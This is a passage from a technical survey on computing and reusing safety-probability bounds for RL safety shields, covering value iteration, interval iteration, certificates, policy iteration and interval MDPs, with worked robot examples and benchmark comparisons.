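These tests measure how far the last update moved the values, which may be a tiny part of the remaining error. If each update multiplies the error by λ, it removes only a fraction 1 − λ of the error. An absolute test with threshold ε can therefore pass while the error is as large as ε/(1 − λ). For the patrolling robot, where λ = 0.99, this is 0.0001 with ε = 10⁻⁶. In the current example, 1 − λ is only 2 · 10⁻⁷, so the test passes after the first update from any starting value.

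In a learning loop, the error can last for many rounds. If the program makes only one update after each batch of data and the estimates stay the same, the stored risk is still only 0.10008 after a thousand rounds. A warm start that stops early stays near the old value, which is unsafe if the risk has risen and too cautious if it has fallen.

Haddad and Monmege produced this failure in PRISM with much less extreme probabilities. In their model, the process starts in the middle of a line and moves to either side with equal probability. It then needs nine successes in a row, each with probability 0.5, to reach the end of that side, and any failure sends it back to the middle. The probability of reaching a given end is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM reported that the iteration had converged under both tests, but it returned 0.000977 under the absolute test and 0.198 under the relative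 one.

According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, most probabilistic model checkers use a threshold of 10⁻⁶ by default. Quatmann and Katoen note that stopping too early also affects practical benchmarks.

A lower threshold helps only if it is low enough for the model. Starting from 0.1, the stuck robot's iteration would need a relative threshold of about 4 · 10⁻¹⁰ and 30 million updates to get within 0.001 of the true risk. If a state leads back to itself, the program can instead remove the loop by dividing the probability of each exit by the total probability of leaving. Here that gives δ/(2δ) = 0.5 immediately.

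Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration uses a similar division for longer loops. It tracks the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability that the outcome is still undecided, and uses both to bound the final value. In an example from Azeem and colleagues, a state returns to itself with probability 0.98 and reaches the target with probability 0.01. Ordinary iteration with two bounds takes 682 updates to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶, while sound value iteration takes one.

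Any method that stops only when a lower and an upper bound are close would have caught the error. On the stuck robot, interval iteration begins with a gap of 1 between the bounds, and after one update the gap is still 0.9999998. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would take about 69 million updates. On Haddad and Monmege's model, interval iteration needed 10,548 updates and placed the probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

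## Reusing bounds with interval iteration and guess-checking methods

Interval iteration computes a valid lower bound and a valid upper bound and stops only when they are close, so the gap between them limits the error of the result. It normally starts from 0 and 1. It can start from old results only if they are still bounds for the new model, and one Bellman update can often confirm this.

### Two iterations that enclose the true values

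Haddad and Monmege run two value iterations on the same model:

1. Simplify the model until its Bellman equations have only one solution.
2. Give every unsettled state the value 0 in the first vector and 1 in the second.
3. Apply the Bellman update to both vectors.
4. Repeat step 3 until the vectors differ by at most ε in every state, then return both.

The first vector never decreases, the second never increases, and both converge to the unique solution. The true values therefore lie between them after every update, and the final intervals have length at most ε. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, two groups found this stopping rule independently.

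In step 1, graph precomputation is enough if the shield only has to avoid bad states. Every run then eventually ends in a settled state, so staying safe is the same as reaching a state whose safety probability is 1, and reachability methods apply directly. For a shield with a goal, the program also has to merge each end component into one state that keeps only the actions that can leave it. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) explains that the upper sequence needs this merging to converge to the true values.

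For the first robot, with the dock at 1 and the pit at 0, the two sequences are:

| Updates | Lower: corridor, ledge | Upper: corridor, ledge | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.8 | 1, 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.848, 0.848 | 0.902, 0.902 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 0.875, 0.875 | 0.875, 0.875 | 0.0000007 |

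Haddad and Monmege also prove a limit on the number of updates needed. For this model with ε = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 11,040, although 50 updates are enough.

If only one state's value is needed, the program can stop as soon as that state's interval is short enough. Haddad and Monmege give a chain of n states in which the initial state needs n − 1 updates, while another state needs a number of updates that grows with n². A shield can't use this shortcut, because it needs the values of all states the agent may visit.

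Hartmanns and Kaminski describe how Baier and colleagues extended interval iteration to expected rewards in 2017. The difficulty with expected rewards is finding an initial upper bound. For probabilities, the upper bound can always start at 1, so reusing an old bound for a shield can save time but is never necessary.

### When old bounds miss the new values

Suppose the last run bounded the values of both the corridor and the ledge between 0.874 and 0.876. New data then lower the probability that creeping reaches the dock from 0.35 to 0.34 and raise the probability that it reaches the pit from 0.05 to 0.06. The probability that it reaches the corridor stays at 0.6, so the true value of both states falls to 0.34/0.4 = 0.85, which is outside the old interval.

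If the program starts interval iteration from the old bounds anyway, with ε = 0.002, it stops after one update because the old run's final bounds were already close enough to satisfy the same stopping rule. It reports that the corridor's value is between 0.874 and 0.876, so a shield that requires 0.86 lets the robot continue.

A smaller ε reduces the error but doesn't restore the guarantee. Both sequences converge to 0.85 from above, and every two updates shrink both the gap between them and their error by 40%. The error of the interval's midpoint therefore remains about 12 times the interval's length. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the program would stop with an error of about 0.000012.

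The first update lowers the ledge's supposed lower bound from 0.874 to 0.8644. This is a sign of a problem, because a lower bound never falls in a correct run of interval iteration.

### Testing a vector with one update

The inductive check can prove that a vector is a valid bound for the new model. For maximal safety, a vector is a lower bound on the true values if one update of the new model lowers none of its entries. Because the update preserves order, further updates can't lower the entries either. They also can't raise them above the values reached by the same number of updates starting from 1. Those values converge to the true values, so the original vector is at or below the true values.

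This argument doesn't require the equations to have a unique solution, so the check works even if end components remain in the model. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* derives it from the Knaster-Tarski theorem, a result about fixed points of order-preserving functions. The paper also explains why upper bounds on safety are harder to prove. If an update raises no value, the vector is at or above the least solution of the equations, but the safety probabilities are the greatest solution, so the test proves an upper bound only if the two solutions are the same.

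The robot's model has three good states. The table shows the results of testing three vectors on the new estimates, with the dock fixed at 1. The corridor and the ledge each have a true value of 0.85.

| Corridor, ledge | After one update | Lower test | Upper test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.875, 0.875 (old values) | 0.875, 0.865 | fails | passes |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 0.84, 0.844 | passes | fails |
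| 0.849, 0.845 | 0.845, 0.8494 | fails | fails |

The old values pass the upper test, so they can serve as the upper start for interval iteration. If creeping had become safer instead, the old values would have passed the lower test, and the shield could have safely kept using them while the program computed better ones. The third vector is below the true values in both states but still fails the lower test, so a valid lower bound can fail the test.

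The upper test can give a false result if the program doesn't fix the dock at 1. For example, if the values are 0.7 for the corridor and the ledge and 0.8 for the dock, one update lowers the ledge to 0.692 and leaves the other two unchanged. No value rises, so the test passes, although all three values are too low. With the dock fixed at 1, the update raises the ledge to 0.8 and the test fails.

*Fixed Point Certificates* adds a ranking function so that the upper test does not depend on the program's graph analysis. The function gives bad states the number 0. Every other state's number must be at least one more than the smallest number among its possible successors, whichever action the agent takes. The pit gets 0, the ledge 1 and the corridor 2, while no finite number works for the dock. A finite number proves that the agent cannot avoid all risk from that state, so only states with finite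 numbers may have an upper bound below 1.

The ranking function depends only on the model graph, so it remains valid while the graph is unchanged. It also remains valid when an existing action gains a possible successor, because this cannot raise the smallest rank among that action's successors. Adding an action or removing a transition may invalidate it.

The lower test can also detect an outdated set of certainly safe states if the program includes those states in the test. When the robot slips for the first time after 500 safe tries, one update lowers the stored value from 1 to about 0.998, so the vector fails the test.

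For a shield with a goal, the roles of the two tests are reversed because the true probabilities are the least solution. The upper test always works, but the lower test needs more information. In the earlier example, states s and t both keep their old value of 0.9 after the update and wrongly pass the simple lower test, although their exit now reaches the goal with probability only 0.5.

*Fixed Point Certificates* prevents this with a second ranking function, which counts steps to the goal using only actions whose value is at least the value given to their state. The exit's value of 0.5 is below 0.9, so only the moves between s and t are allowed, and these never reach the goal. Neither state therefore has a finite step count, so the certificate is invalid.

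### Repairing a vector that fails

The simplest way to repair a lower bound is to set to 0 every state whose value fell, then test again, repeating until no value falls. This keeps the old values in parts of the model that do not depend on those states. For the robot, it discards every old value and leaves the program with a cold start, because once the ledge is set to 0, the corridor's value falls in the next test.

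A better repair lowers each value only as far as necessary. Let w(s) be the expected number of steps from s until the agent reaches a settled state, under the policy that takes longest. It is finite because no end components remain among the unsettled states. If the largest fall in the test was δ, the program replaces each old value V(s) with

V(s) − δ · w(s),

or with 0 if the result is negative.

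The new vector passes the test because the expected value of w after one step is at most w(s) − 1, whichever action the agent takes. Updating the new vector therefore gives at least V(s) − δ − δ · (w(s) − 1), which equals V(s) − δ · w(s).

The value of w is 4 on the ledge and 5 in the corridor. The old values fell by at most 0.01, so the repaired lower bounds are 0.835 for the ledge and 0.825 for the corridor. One update gives 0.835 for both states, so neither falls. For an upper bound, the program adds δ · w(s), where δ is now the largest rise, and caps the result at 1.

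Interval iteration can then start from the repaired values as lower bounds and the old values, which are still upper bounds. It needs 43 updates to reach a gap of 10⁻⁶, compared with 50 from a cold start at 0 and 1. In this model, the first few updates of a cold start already bring the bounds close together, so starting from tighter bounds saves few updates.

The patrolling robot shows the limits of reusing bounds. One update with the new estimates raises its old value from 0.8 to 0.8015, so the old value passes the lower test. The robot's expected exit time is 100 steps, which gives an upper bound of 0.8 + 100 · 0.0015 = 0.95, the exact value. Interval iteration still needs 1,186 updates from these bounds, compared with 1,375 from 0 and 1, because the lower sequence must rise from 0.8 to 0.95.

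Computing w from scratch can take as many updates as computing the safety probabilities. But w does not have to be exact. It only has to satisfy

w(s) ≥ 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) · w(s′)

for every unsettled state and every action, with w = 0 in settled states. If no distribution has changed by more than η, and q = η · (the largest old w) is below 1, the old w divided by 1 − q satisfies this condition on the new model. With η = 0.0015 and a largest w of 100, the program only has to increase w by about 18%.

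No published benchmark seems to include starting from bounds repaired in this way. Running the old policy on the new model also gives valid lower bounds.

### Widening the bounds in advance

The program could also widen the old bounds, without testing them, by the most that any value can have changed. Chatterjee's bound for models with the same graph, (1 + r)²ⁿ − 1, is a general formula for this change. For n = 400 states and r = 0.001, it allows a change of about 1.2, so the widened bounds are just 0 and 1.

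To limit the widening to 0.01 in a model of this size, r must be at most about 0.000012. If the agent has seen a rare transition k times, seeing it once more raises its estimated probability by a factor of about 1 + 1/k. Keeping r that small would therefore require about 80,000 earlier observations of the transition.

The exit times give a much smaller bound. If no distribution has changed by more than η, a lower bound that passed the test on the old model can fall by at most η in one update of the new one. Subtracting η · w(s), with w computed on the new model, is therefore always enough. For the robot, this subtracts 0.05 in the corridor and 0.04 on the ledge, while the true values fell by 0.025. Measuring the fall δ with one update takes little computation and often gives a tighter result, since δ can be much smaller than η.

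The program can also build in this margin before the new data arrive. It subtracts η · w(s), computed with the old exit times, from the old safety probabilities and gives the resulting vector to the shield. This vector passes the lower test on every model whose distributions differ from the old ones by at most η. Until some distribution moves further than that, the shield only has to recompute the action values from the new estimates and the stored state bounds.

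The margin makes the shield stricter. A margin of η = 0.01 lowers the ledge's value from 0.875 to 0.835. For the patrolling robot, a margin of only 0.0001 lowers the value by 0.01. Long loops slow recomputation and also make large margins reduce the value more, so the margin is least useful on the models that take longest to solve.

Bounds from a model with probability intervals need no widening if the new intervals all lie within the old ones.

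### Guessing the second bound

Optimistic value iteration avoids running the upper sequence from 1. Hartmanns and Kaminski observed that ordinary value iteration usually gives accurate results and only lacks a proof of their accuracy. Their method works on reachability probabilities as follows:

1. Run ordinary value iteration from below until the values hardly change.
2. Add a small margin to every value and use the result as a guess for the upper bound.
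3. Update both vectors. If no guessed value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. Continue updating both vectors until the gap is small enough.
4. If every guess rises, or one falls below its lower bound, go back to step 1 with a smaller threshold.

If some guesses rise and others fall, the program continues with step 3 for a while before abandoning the check. Hartmanns and Kaminski's implementation abandons the check once it has taken more than ten times as many updates as the preceding run of value iteration.

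In the worked example, the true probability is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05. The first run stops at 0.42, so the guess is 0.47. One update raises the guess to 0.476, so the program rejects it. Four more passes bring the lower value to about 0.474 and the guess to 0.524. This time the guess falls to 0.519, no other guess rises, and the program stops. Two other states in the example form an end component with a true value of 0.4. Their guesses stay at 0.45, which is still a valid upper bound.

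A shield would use this method to compute the minimal risk. The lower sequence understates this risk, so the shield can rely only on the guessed upper bound. Old results could supply the starting vector, which the algorithm takes as an input and which can be any vector at or below the true risks. An old risk vector could also serve as the first guess. If the model has become safer, the old risks may pass the check immediately.

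For example, if creeping reaches the dock with probability 0.36 and the pit with 0.04, the old risk of 0.125 on the ledge falls to 0.115 after one update. The program has then proved that the risk is at most 0.125 without running the lower sequence. If creeping has become more dangerous, the old risks fail this check and need the repair described above.

Hartmanns and Kaminski tested neither use of old results. Their experiments start from the standard lower values and derive each guess from the latest lower vector. They also skip merging end components for reachability, so the method is not guaranteed to finish in general, though it did on every model they tested.

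### Bounds that need no starting values

Quatmann and Katoen derive both bounds from the iteration itself. For each unsettled state, sound value iteration tracks the probability x of having reached the target within k steps and the probability y that the outcome is still undecided. For a model without choices, it computes x/(1 − y) in every unsettled state. If ℓ is the smallest of these ratios and u the largest, the true value of each state lies between

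x + y · ℓ and x + y · u.

For the patrolling robot, the first update gives x = 0.0095 and y = 0.99. The ratio x/(1 − y) is 0.0095/0.01 = 0.95, so both bounds already equal the true value. In an example from Quatmann and Katoen with three unsettled states, all ratios equal 0.75 after three updates. Reusing an old result could save almost no work in either case.

When the agent has a choice of actions, the method uses u to decide which action is best. It can start from known bounds, and Quatmann and Katoen show that it then never needs more updates than interval iteration with the same bounds. But it accepts only one lower bound and one upper bound for all unsettled states. If one state has a safety probability near 0 and another has one near 1, these bounds can be only slightly tighter than 0 and 1. Old values are therefore most useful when all unsettled states have similar values, as in the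 first robot's model. The program has to test the old values before using them.

Quatmann and Katoen computed starting bounds from the model being checked, and also ran the method without starting bounds. The method was competitive with interval iteration in both settings. They did not try bounds from an earlier model.

Interval iteration can update some states more often than others and still keep valid bounds, whereas sound value iteration has to update all states together. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* uses interval iteration this way to concentrate on states that matter for the result. Interval iteration is therefore better suited to the methods that update only states near a change.

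### Guessing the value of one state

Chatterjee and colleagues guess a value for a single state instead of a whole vector. The program treats that state as final, computes the values of the others, and then updates the guessed state once. If the result is above or below the guess, the true value is on the same side. The program repeats this with new guesses to narrow the interval that contains the true value.

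For the robot with the more dangerous creeping, the corridor's old value of 0.875 could be the first guess. Fixing the corridor at this value breaks the loop, so the ledge gets its value of 0.865 in one update. The corridor leads only to the ledge, so it would also get 0.865. This is below the guess, so the true value is below 0.875. A second guess of 0.84 gives 0.844, so the true value is above 0.84. Two guesses, each needing one update, have reduced the length of the interval from 1 to 0.035.

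Guessing speeds up the computation when the guessed state breaks up slow loops. For models without choices, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that guessing the values of at most 9√n of n states avoids the worst-case exponential number of updates. In practice, they found it faster to guess fewer states. Their program picks a state with a wide interval and many connections, checks the guess with a limited number of updates, and solves the smaller problem recursively if these are inconclusive.

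Within a single model, the program also keeps some bounds from one guess to the next. A vector computed with a guess that was too low contains lower bounds for all states, and one computed with a guess that was too high contains upper bounds. If new data changed the model, the program would have to check those bounds again, but it could still use the old values as first guesses and select the same states as before. Chatterjee and colleagues did not test this kind of reuse across models.

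### Certificates and rounding errors

A certificate consists of the vector and any ranking function needed to prove a bound, so that a separate program can check the result. *Fixed Point Certificates* includes such a checker, which its developers proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Checking takes one exact update and a comparison for every state, however many updates the original computation took.

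The learning loop could reuse an old certificate by checking it again on the new model. If it is still valid, the shield has a proved bound without further iteration. But a certificate with a precision of 10⁻⁶ leaves almost no margin, so even a slight increase in danger is likely to invalidate it. One with a margin of η · w(s) would last longer. The paper tests certificates only on the models for which Storm computed them.

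Rounding can break the check even on an unchanged model. Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates in the experiments because its floating-point results were slightly too high or too low. The paper tests two remedies. The first rounds all results downwards in the lower sequence and upwards in the upper one. The second, called smoothing, replaces the usual update with

γ · old value + (1 − γ) · updated value.

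Smoothing slows convergence but makes the last differences large enough not to be rounded away. The best variant of interval iteration combined safe rounding with γ = 0.05. A program that reuses stored bounds therefore shouldn't treat every tiny decrease as a real change. It can lower the stored values slightly with the repair above and test them again, or run the test in exact arithmetic.

For most models, creating a certificate took up to twice as long as exact computation alone, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the limits. The verified checker took a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million. It spent much of that time reading the files, which a checker built into the learning loop could avoid.

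### How the methods compare

The benchmarks compare different methods on the same model and don't pass results from one version of a model to the next.

| Source | Method tested | Instances | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quatmann and Katoen | Sound value iteration | 130 | About 20% faster than interval iteration on average |
| Hartmanns and Kaminski | Optimistic value iteration | 94 | Mostly less than 50% slower than ordinary value iteration, with correct results |
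| Chatterjee and colleagues | Value iteration with guessing | 474 | Fastest on 86; another method faster on 83 |
| *Fixed Point Certificates* | Exact policy iteration or interval iteration, with certificates | 447 | Valid certificates for 396 |

Half of the instances used by Hartmanns and Kaminski concern reachability and half concern expected rewards. For reachability, no method was clearly fastest when each did only the preprocessing it needs. When all methods started from the same preprocessed model, optimistic value iteration was faster than the other two on all but six instances. The second comparison is more relevant to a loop with a fixed model graph, because the program can store the preprocessing.

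Chatterjee and colleagues began with 636 instances and left out 162 on which some method failed or took more than ten minutes. All methods finished within 0.1 seconds on 170 of the rest, and on another 135 their times differed by at most 10%. On the 86 instances where guessing was fastest, it was on average 1.33 times as fast as interval iteration, 2.71 times as fast as optimistic value iteration and 1.28 times as fast as sound value iteration. Where another method was fastest, its average advantage over guessing was at most 16%.

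*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compares Storm's value iteration, which guarantees a maximum error, with a tool that uses linear programming and another that explores only part of the model. Storm was faster on all benchmarks but one, where exploring a small part of the model was enough. After comparing algorithms on three benchmark sets, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) recommend ordinary or optimistic value iteration as a default and other algorithms for specific settings.

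For many models, computing guaranteed bounds from scratch is already so fast that reusing old bounds saves little time. Reuse can save more time on models where the lower sequence converges slowly. Optimistic value iteration did worst on some of these, such as the chain by Haddad and Monmege, because its early guesses are too low and it has to keep returning to the lower sequence. Better guesses from an earlier round might avoid some of those returns, but sound value iteration or a guessed state may remove the slow loop without any old results.

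## Reusing the old policy

New data change most of the values that depend on them but often leave the best action in each state the same. On the first robot's ledge, creeping ends at the dock or in the pit with a total probability of 0.4 and otherwise leads back to the corridor. If each creep reaches the dock with probability d, a robot that always creeps is safe with probability d/0.4. Dashing is safe with probability 0.8, so creeping is safer as long as d is above 0.32. When the estimate of d falls from 0.35 to 0.34, the safest policy is still to creep. A program that has stored this policy only has to compute how safe the policy is on the new model.

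### Policy iteration

Policy iteration goes through a sequence of policies, each at least as good as the one before:

1. Pick any policy that assigns one action to each state.
2. Evaluate it by computing the safety probability of every state under this policy.
3. Compute all action values from these probabilities. Wherever another action has a higher value than the current one, switch to the best action.
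4. Repeat from step 2 until no state switches.

With a fixed policy there is no maximum to take, so step 2 only requires solving one linear equation per unsettled state. Forejt and colleagues explain in their 2011 tutorial that the procedure must end if the program switches actions only when the new one is strictly better, because there are only finitely many such policies.

For the robot with d = 0.34, the program starts from the old policy, which creeps. The equations are V(corridor) = V(ledge) and V(ledge) = 0.6 · V(corridor) + 0.34, so both values are 0.34/0.4 = 0.85. Dashing is worth only 0.8, so the policy stays the same and the program stops after one evaluation. Value iteration from the old values of 0.875 would take 40 updates to get within a millionth of the same answer.

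*Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) changes only the first step, which chooses an initial action for each state. A state starts with its old action if it is in both the old and new models with the same available actions. The program picks a new action for every other state. It then splits the new model into SCCs and runs policy iteration on each, starting with those furthest downstream. The method allows states and transitions to appear or disappear. In a learning loop where only the estimates change, every state starts with its old action.

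### A lower bound that errs towards caution

No policy can exceed the maximal safety probability of the new model, so evaluating the old policy on the new model gives a lower bound on that probability for every state. The old values may not be lower bounds, because they were computed for the old model.

Suppose creeping becomes even more dangerous, with d = 0.30 and a 0.1 probability of falling into the pit. Dashing is now the safest action, and a shield with θ = 0.21 requires a safety probability of 0.79.

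| Action | Value from the old state values | Value from the old policy, evaluated on the new model | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "On" (corridor) | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Dash | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Creep | 0.825 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With the old values, the shield would allow creeping, which is too dangerous. With the old policy, it would correctly block creeping but also block "on", which is safe enough. The program corrects this with one improvement step, in which it switches the action at the ledge to dashing, evaluates the policy again and gets 0.8 for both states. If it runs out of time before that step, the shield is stricter than necessary but doesn't allow any action that misses the threshold.

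This holds only for a fixed threshold. A rule that compares each action with the safest one can become too permissive when the program underestimates how safe the safest action is.

The bound can also be very loose when the model graph changes. If the old policy was to stay in one place and the robot then slips for the first time, as in the earlier example, this policy's safety probability drops to 0, although leaving is safe with probability 0.6. The improvement step immediately finds that leaving is safer, but a shield that used the bound without improving the policy would have no useful information about the states that lead there.

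A program that uses value iteration can evaluate the old policy first and start from the resulting values. For a shield with a goal, these are at or below the true values, so the iteration can't get stuck above them, as it can when it starts from the old values. Hartmanns and colleagues note that most participants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration. Storm can accept an old policy as a hint.

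### Policies that go round in circles

For goals that the agent must reach, it matters which of several equally good actions the program stored. In the earlier pair of states, where s leads only to t, the actions "exit" and "back" in t both had the value 0.9. New data then lowered the value of "exit" to 0.5. If the program stored "exit", evaluating it on the new model gives the correct value immediately.

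If it stored "back", the robot never reaches the goal and the policy's true value is 0. But the equations for this policy are V(s) = V(t) and V(t) = V(s), which hold whenever the two values are equal. A linear equation solver may fail on them, and an iterative evaluation that starts from the old values stays at 0.9. The program first has to find the states from which the policy can never reach the goal and set their values to 0. "Exit" is then strictly better, so the improvement step selects it. The program can also repair the starting policy before evaluating it. *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* (2009), for example, starts policy iteration from a "proper" policy, meaning one that is certain to reach the goal.

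Requiring strict improvement prevents the problem from recurring. Once both states have the value 0.5, "back" is as good as "exit", and a program that switched between equally good actions could return to the loop.

A shield that only has to avoid bad states has the opposite problem, because looping forever may be the safest behaviour. Suppose the robot's corridor gains the action "wait". Waiting forever would avoid the bad states with probability 1. The old policy gives the corridor a value of 0.875, and waiting once before continuing has the same value, so the program doesn't switch to waiting. Graph precomputation prevents this by setting the corridor's value to 1 beforehand. The tutorial's pseudocode for policy iteration takes only the model and the target states as inputs, so an implementation has to add this step.

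### How accurate the evaluation has to be

The lower bound is only as accurate as the evaluation of the old policy. The earlier robot whose computed risk stayed at 0.1 instead of 0.5 had no choice of action, so its old policy was still optimal. Evaluating that policy by iterating from the old risk would give 0.1 again, while solving the equation directly gives 0.5.

Direct solution takes much more work on large models. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found exact policy iteration practical only for small problems, since the work for Gaussian elimination grows with the cube of the number of states. PRISM's approximate evaluation was much faster. Splitting a model into SCCs can reduce the work of elimination. By the cubic rule, one SCC of 10,000 states takes ten thousand times as much work as a hundred SCCs of 100 states. According to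 Hartmanns and Kaminski, Storm combines SCCs, policy iteration and elimination when a user asks for exact results.

Apart from rounding errors, an approximate evaluation still gives a valid bound if it starts with all unsettled states at 0, as the lower sequence in interval iteration does. Starting from the old values may be faster, but the program then has to run the lower test before using the result.

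### What the old policy saved in practice

Reusing the old policy avoids evaluating the worse policies that a fresh start would try first, but the final policy still has to be evaluated. The 2011 tutorial compares policy iteration from an arbitrary start with Gauss-Seidel value iteration, which gives an idea of how much work reuse could save.

| Model and property | Policies evaluated | Passes, policy iteration | Passes, Gauss-Seidel value iteration |
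| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firewire, "deadline" | 1 | 614 | 614 |
| Consensus, "c2" | 6 | 35,687 | 35,403 |
| Consensus, "disagree" | 52 | 83,775 | 45,432 |
| Zeroconf, "deadline" | 18 | 758 | 81 |

For Firewire, the first policy was already the best, so reusing an old policy could not save anything. If evaluating the best policy takes about as many passes as Gauss-Seidel value iteration, a perfect starting policy would save almost no passes on the first consensus property, nearly half on the second and about nine tenths on Zeroconf. Even then, policy iteration would only match value iteration from a cold start, which was about as fast or faster on every model in the tutorial.

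The 2012 experiments by Forejt and colleagues fit this pattern. Each row below gives the total verification time for a series of models in which one parameter increases from one model to the next, such as the number of probes that a Zeroconf device sends before it claims an address. The times in both columns are for policy iteration on SCCs.

| Series | Fresh start each time (seconds) | Starting from the old policy (seconds) |
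| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroconf, 60,000 hosts, 10–20 probes | 9,333.9 | 4,218.4 |
| Zeroconf, 60,000 hosts, 1–5 probes | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Consensus, 4 processes, K = 1–20 | 1,029.1 | 666.5 |
| Mars rover (mer), N = 400–500 | 695.9 | 683.3 |
| Firewire, deadline 3,000–3,050 | 174 | 181.6 |

The largest Zeroconf series took less than half as long when reusing the old policy, while the last Firewire series took 4% longer. Forejt and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to the structure of the state space. They report outperforming the original algorithms on each case study, but left out those algorithms' times for lack of space.

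None of these series involves re-estimating probabilities from data. Policy reuse should work better in that case, since the states and actions stay the same. But if a new batch of data changes estimates throughout the model, the program still has to evaluate the old policy on the whole model.

### Rebuilding only part of the model

The same paper also speeds up the step before verification, in which PRISM turns a model description into a list of states and transitions. A description consists of commands, each with a guard, a condition that determines the states in which the command applies. In the Zeroconf model, one command sends another probe if fewer than K have been sent, and a second command ends the sending phase when the number reaches K. If K rises from 4 to 5, the truth values of these guards change only in states where four or five probes have been sent. The program re-examines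 the existing states among them, explores any new states they lead to, and deletes states it can no longer reach.

For the Mars rover series with N = 400–500, not rebuilding the state list cut construction time from 4,375.7 to 358.3 seconds. The total time for construction and verification fell from about 5,072 to 1,042 seconds, and reusing the old policy accounted for less than 13 seconds of that reduction.

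The method handles parameters in guards but not in probabilities. For changed probabilities, the paper refers to the SCC method of Kwiatkowska and colleagues. Ujma's *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime* (2015) calls construction straightforward when the graph stays the same, because the tool stores each probability as a formula and evaluates it with the new parameters. Incremental construction is useful if the designers change, for example, a battery capacity or a mission length.

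Ujma proves that the incremental method produces the same model as a complete rebuild and describes an extension for probability changes that add or remove transitions. For such changes, the program re-examines every state to which the affected command applies. In a Firewire model with about 3.4 million states, raising the deadline by one added only 601. Building the two models took 8.4 seconds each on average when the second was built incrementally, compared with 15.4 seconds when PRISM built both from scratch with the same kind of data structure.

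### Starting a linear program from a policy

A linear program asks for the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. For the robot with d = 0.30, the safety probabilities are the values that minimise V(corridor) + V(ledge) subject to

V(corridor) ≥ V(ledge),
V(ledge) ≥ 0.8,
V(ledge) ≥ 0.6 · V(corridor) + 0.30.

Each action has one constraint. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) includes a short Python program that builds such constraints from a Storm model, after graph analysis has fixed the states with known values.

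The simplex method, a standard solver, moves between candidate solutions called bases. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (Giro, 2012) shows that a policy determines a basis, in which the constraints of the policy's chosen actions hold with equality. The old policy, "on" and "creep", gives 0.75 for both states. This violates the constraint for dashing by 0.05, so the solver replaces "creep" with "dash" and arrives at 0.8. This step is the same as a policy improvement, and Giro describes the dual simplex method, the variant he recommends, as a form of policy iteration.

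Policies that cycle among states cause problems here too. When maximizing the probability of reaching a goal, the policy must have some chance of reaching it from every unsettled state, or its equations may not form a basis. When minimizing risk, any policy works once graph precomputation has removed the states that can avoid danger.

Giro took policies from PRISM's value iteration and solved the linear programs in exact arithmetic. The times below are for the dual simplex method alone.

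| Model | Unsettled states | Default start (seconds) | Start from PRISM's policy (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WLAN (5) | 12,309 | 326.64 | 0.15 |
| Consensus (4, 2) | 21,690 | 1,951.91 | 0.37 |
| Consensus (3, 5) | 5,959 | 105.36 | 1.87 |

The last row most closely resembles starting from a slightly outdated policy. PRISM's policy wasn't optimal there, and in a separate run with the same stopping threshold, the solver needed 94 steps to correct it. Even with the strictest threshold its number format allows, PRISM didn't find an optimal policy.

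In a learning loop, the old policy could serve as the starting policy, replacing the value iteration that took 20.41 of the 21.01 seconds for consensus (4, 2). Giro didn't test policies from an earlier model. Forejt and colleagues left linear programming out of their 2011 comparison because it didn't scale to models with 166,000 or more states. Linear programming therefore suits small shields that need exact values.

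## Models with intervals instead of single probabilities

The methods so far treat every estimated probability as the true one. If 96 of 100 observed crossings were safe, a shield that requires a safety probability of at least 0.95 allows "cross". But a crossing whose true safety probability is only 0.93 would still produce 96 or more safe crossings out of 100 about one time in six. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) found that shields built from observed frequencies alone often missed the required safety level when data were scarce.

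An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead. Its robust safety probability is the highest safety probability that a policy can guarantee under the worst probabilities within the limits. For every good state it satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over T of Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where T ranges over the distributions that respect the intervals. Galesloot and colleagues prove that the robust values are lower bounds on the true ones if the intervals contain the true probabilities.

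The minimum is taken separately for each state and action. If the same estimate appears in many places, like the turn probabilities of Jansen's ghosts, the worst case can combine values that cannot all be true at once, which makes the shield stricter than necessary. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that without this independence, the problem is NP-hard in general.

### Three estimators

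Suppose k of N tries led to a given successor, and the action has m possible successors.

- A smoothed point estimate adds w − 1 imaginary observations to each successor, which gives (k + w − 1)/(N + m(w − 1)). The result is an ordinary MDP.
- A Hoeffding interval extends a distance η = √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) to either side of an estimate. Here δ is the permitted chance of error for this transition. If these chances add up to 0.1 over the model, all intervals are right together with probability at least 0.9.
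- A linearly updating interval [l, u] has a strength n, the number of observations it counts for. New data change the limits to (n·l + k)/(n + N) and (n·u + k)/(n + N), and the strength to n + N. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, keep two strengths and use the smaller one when the data contradict the interval.

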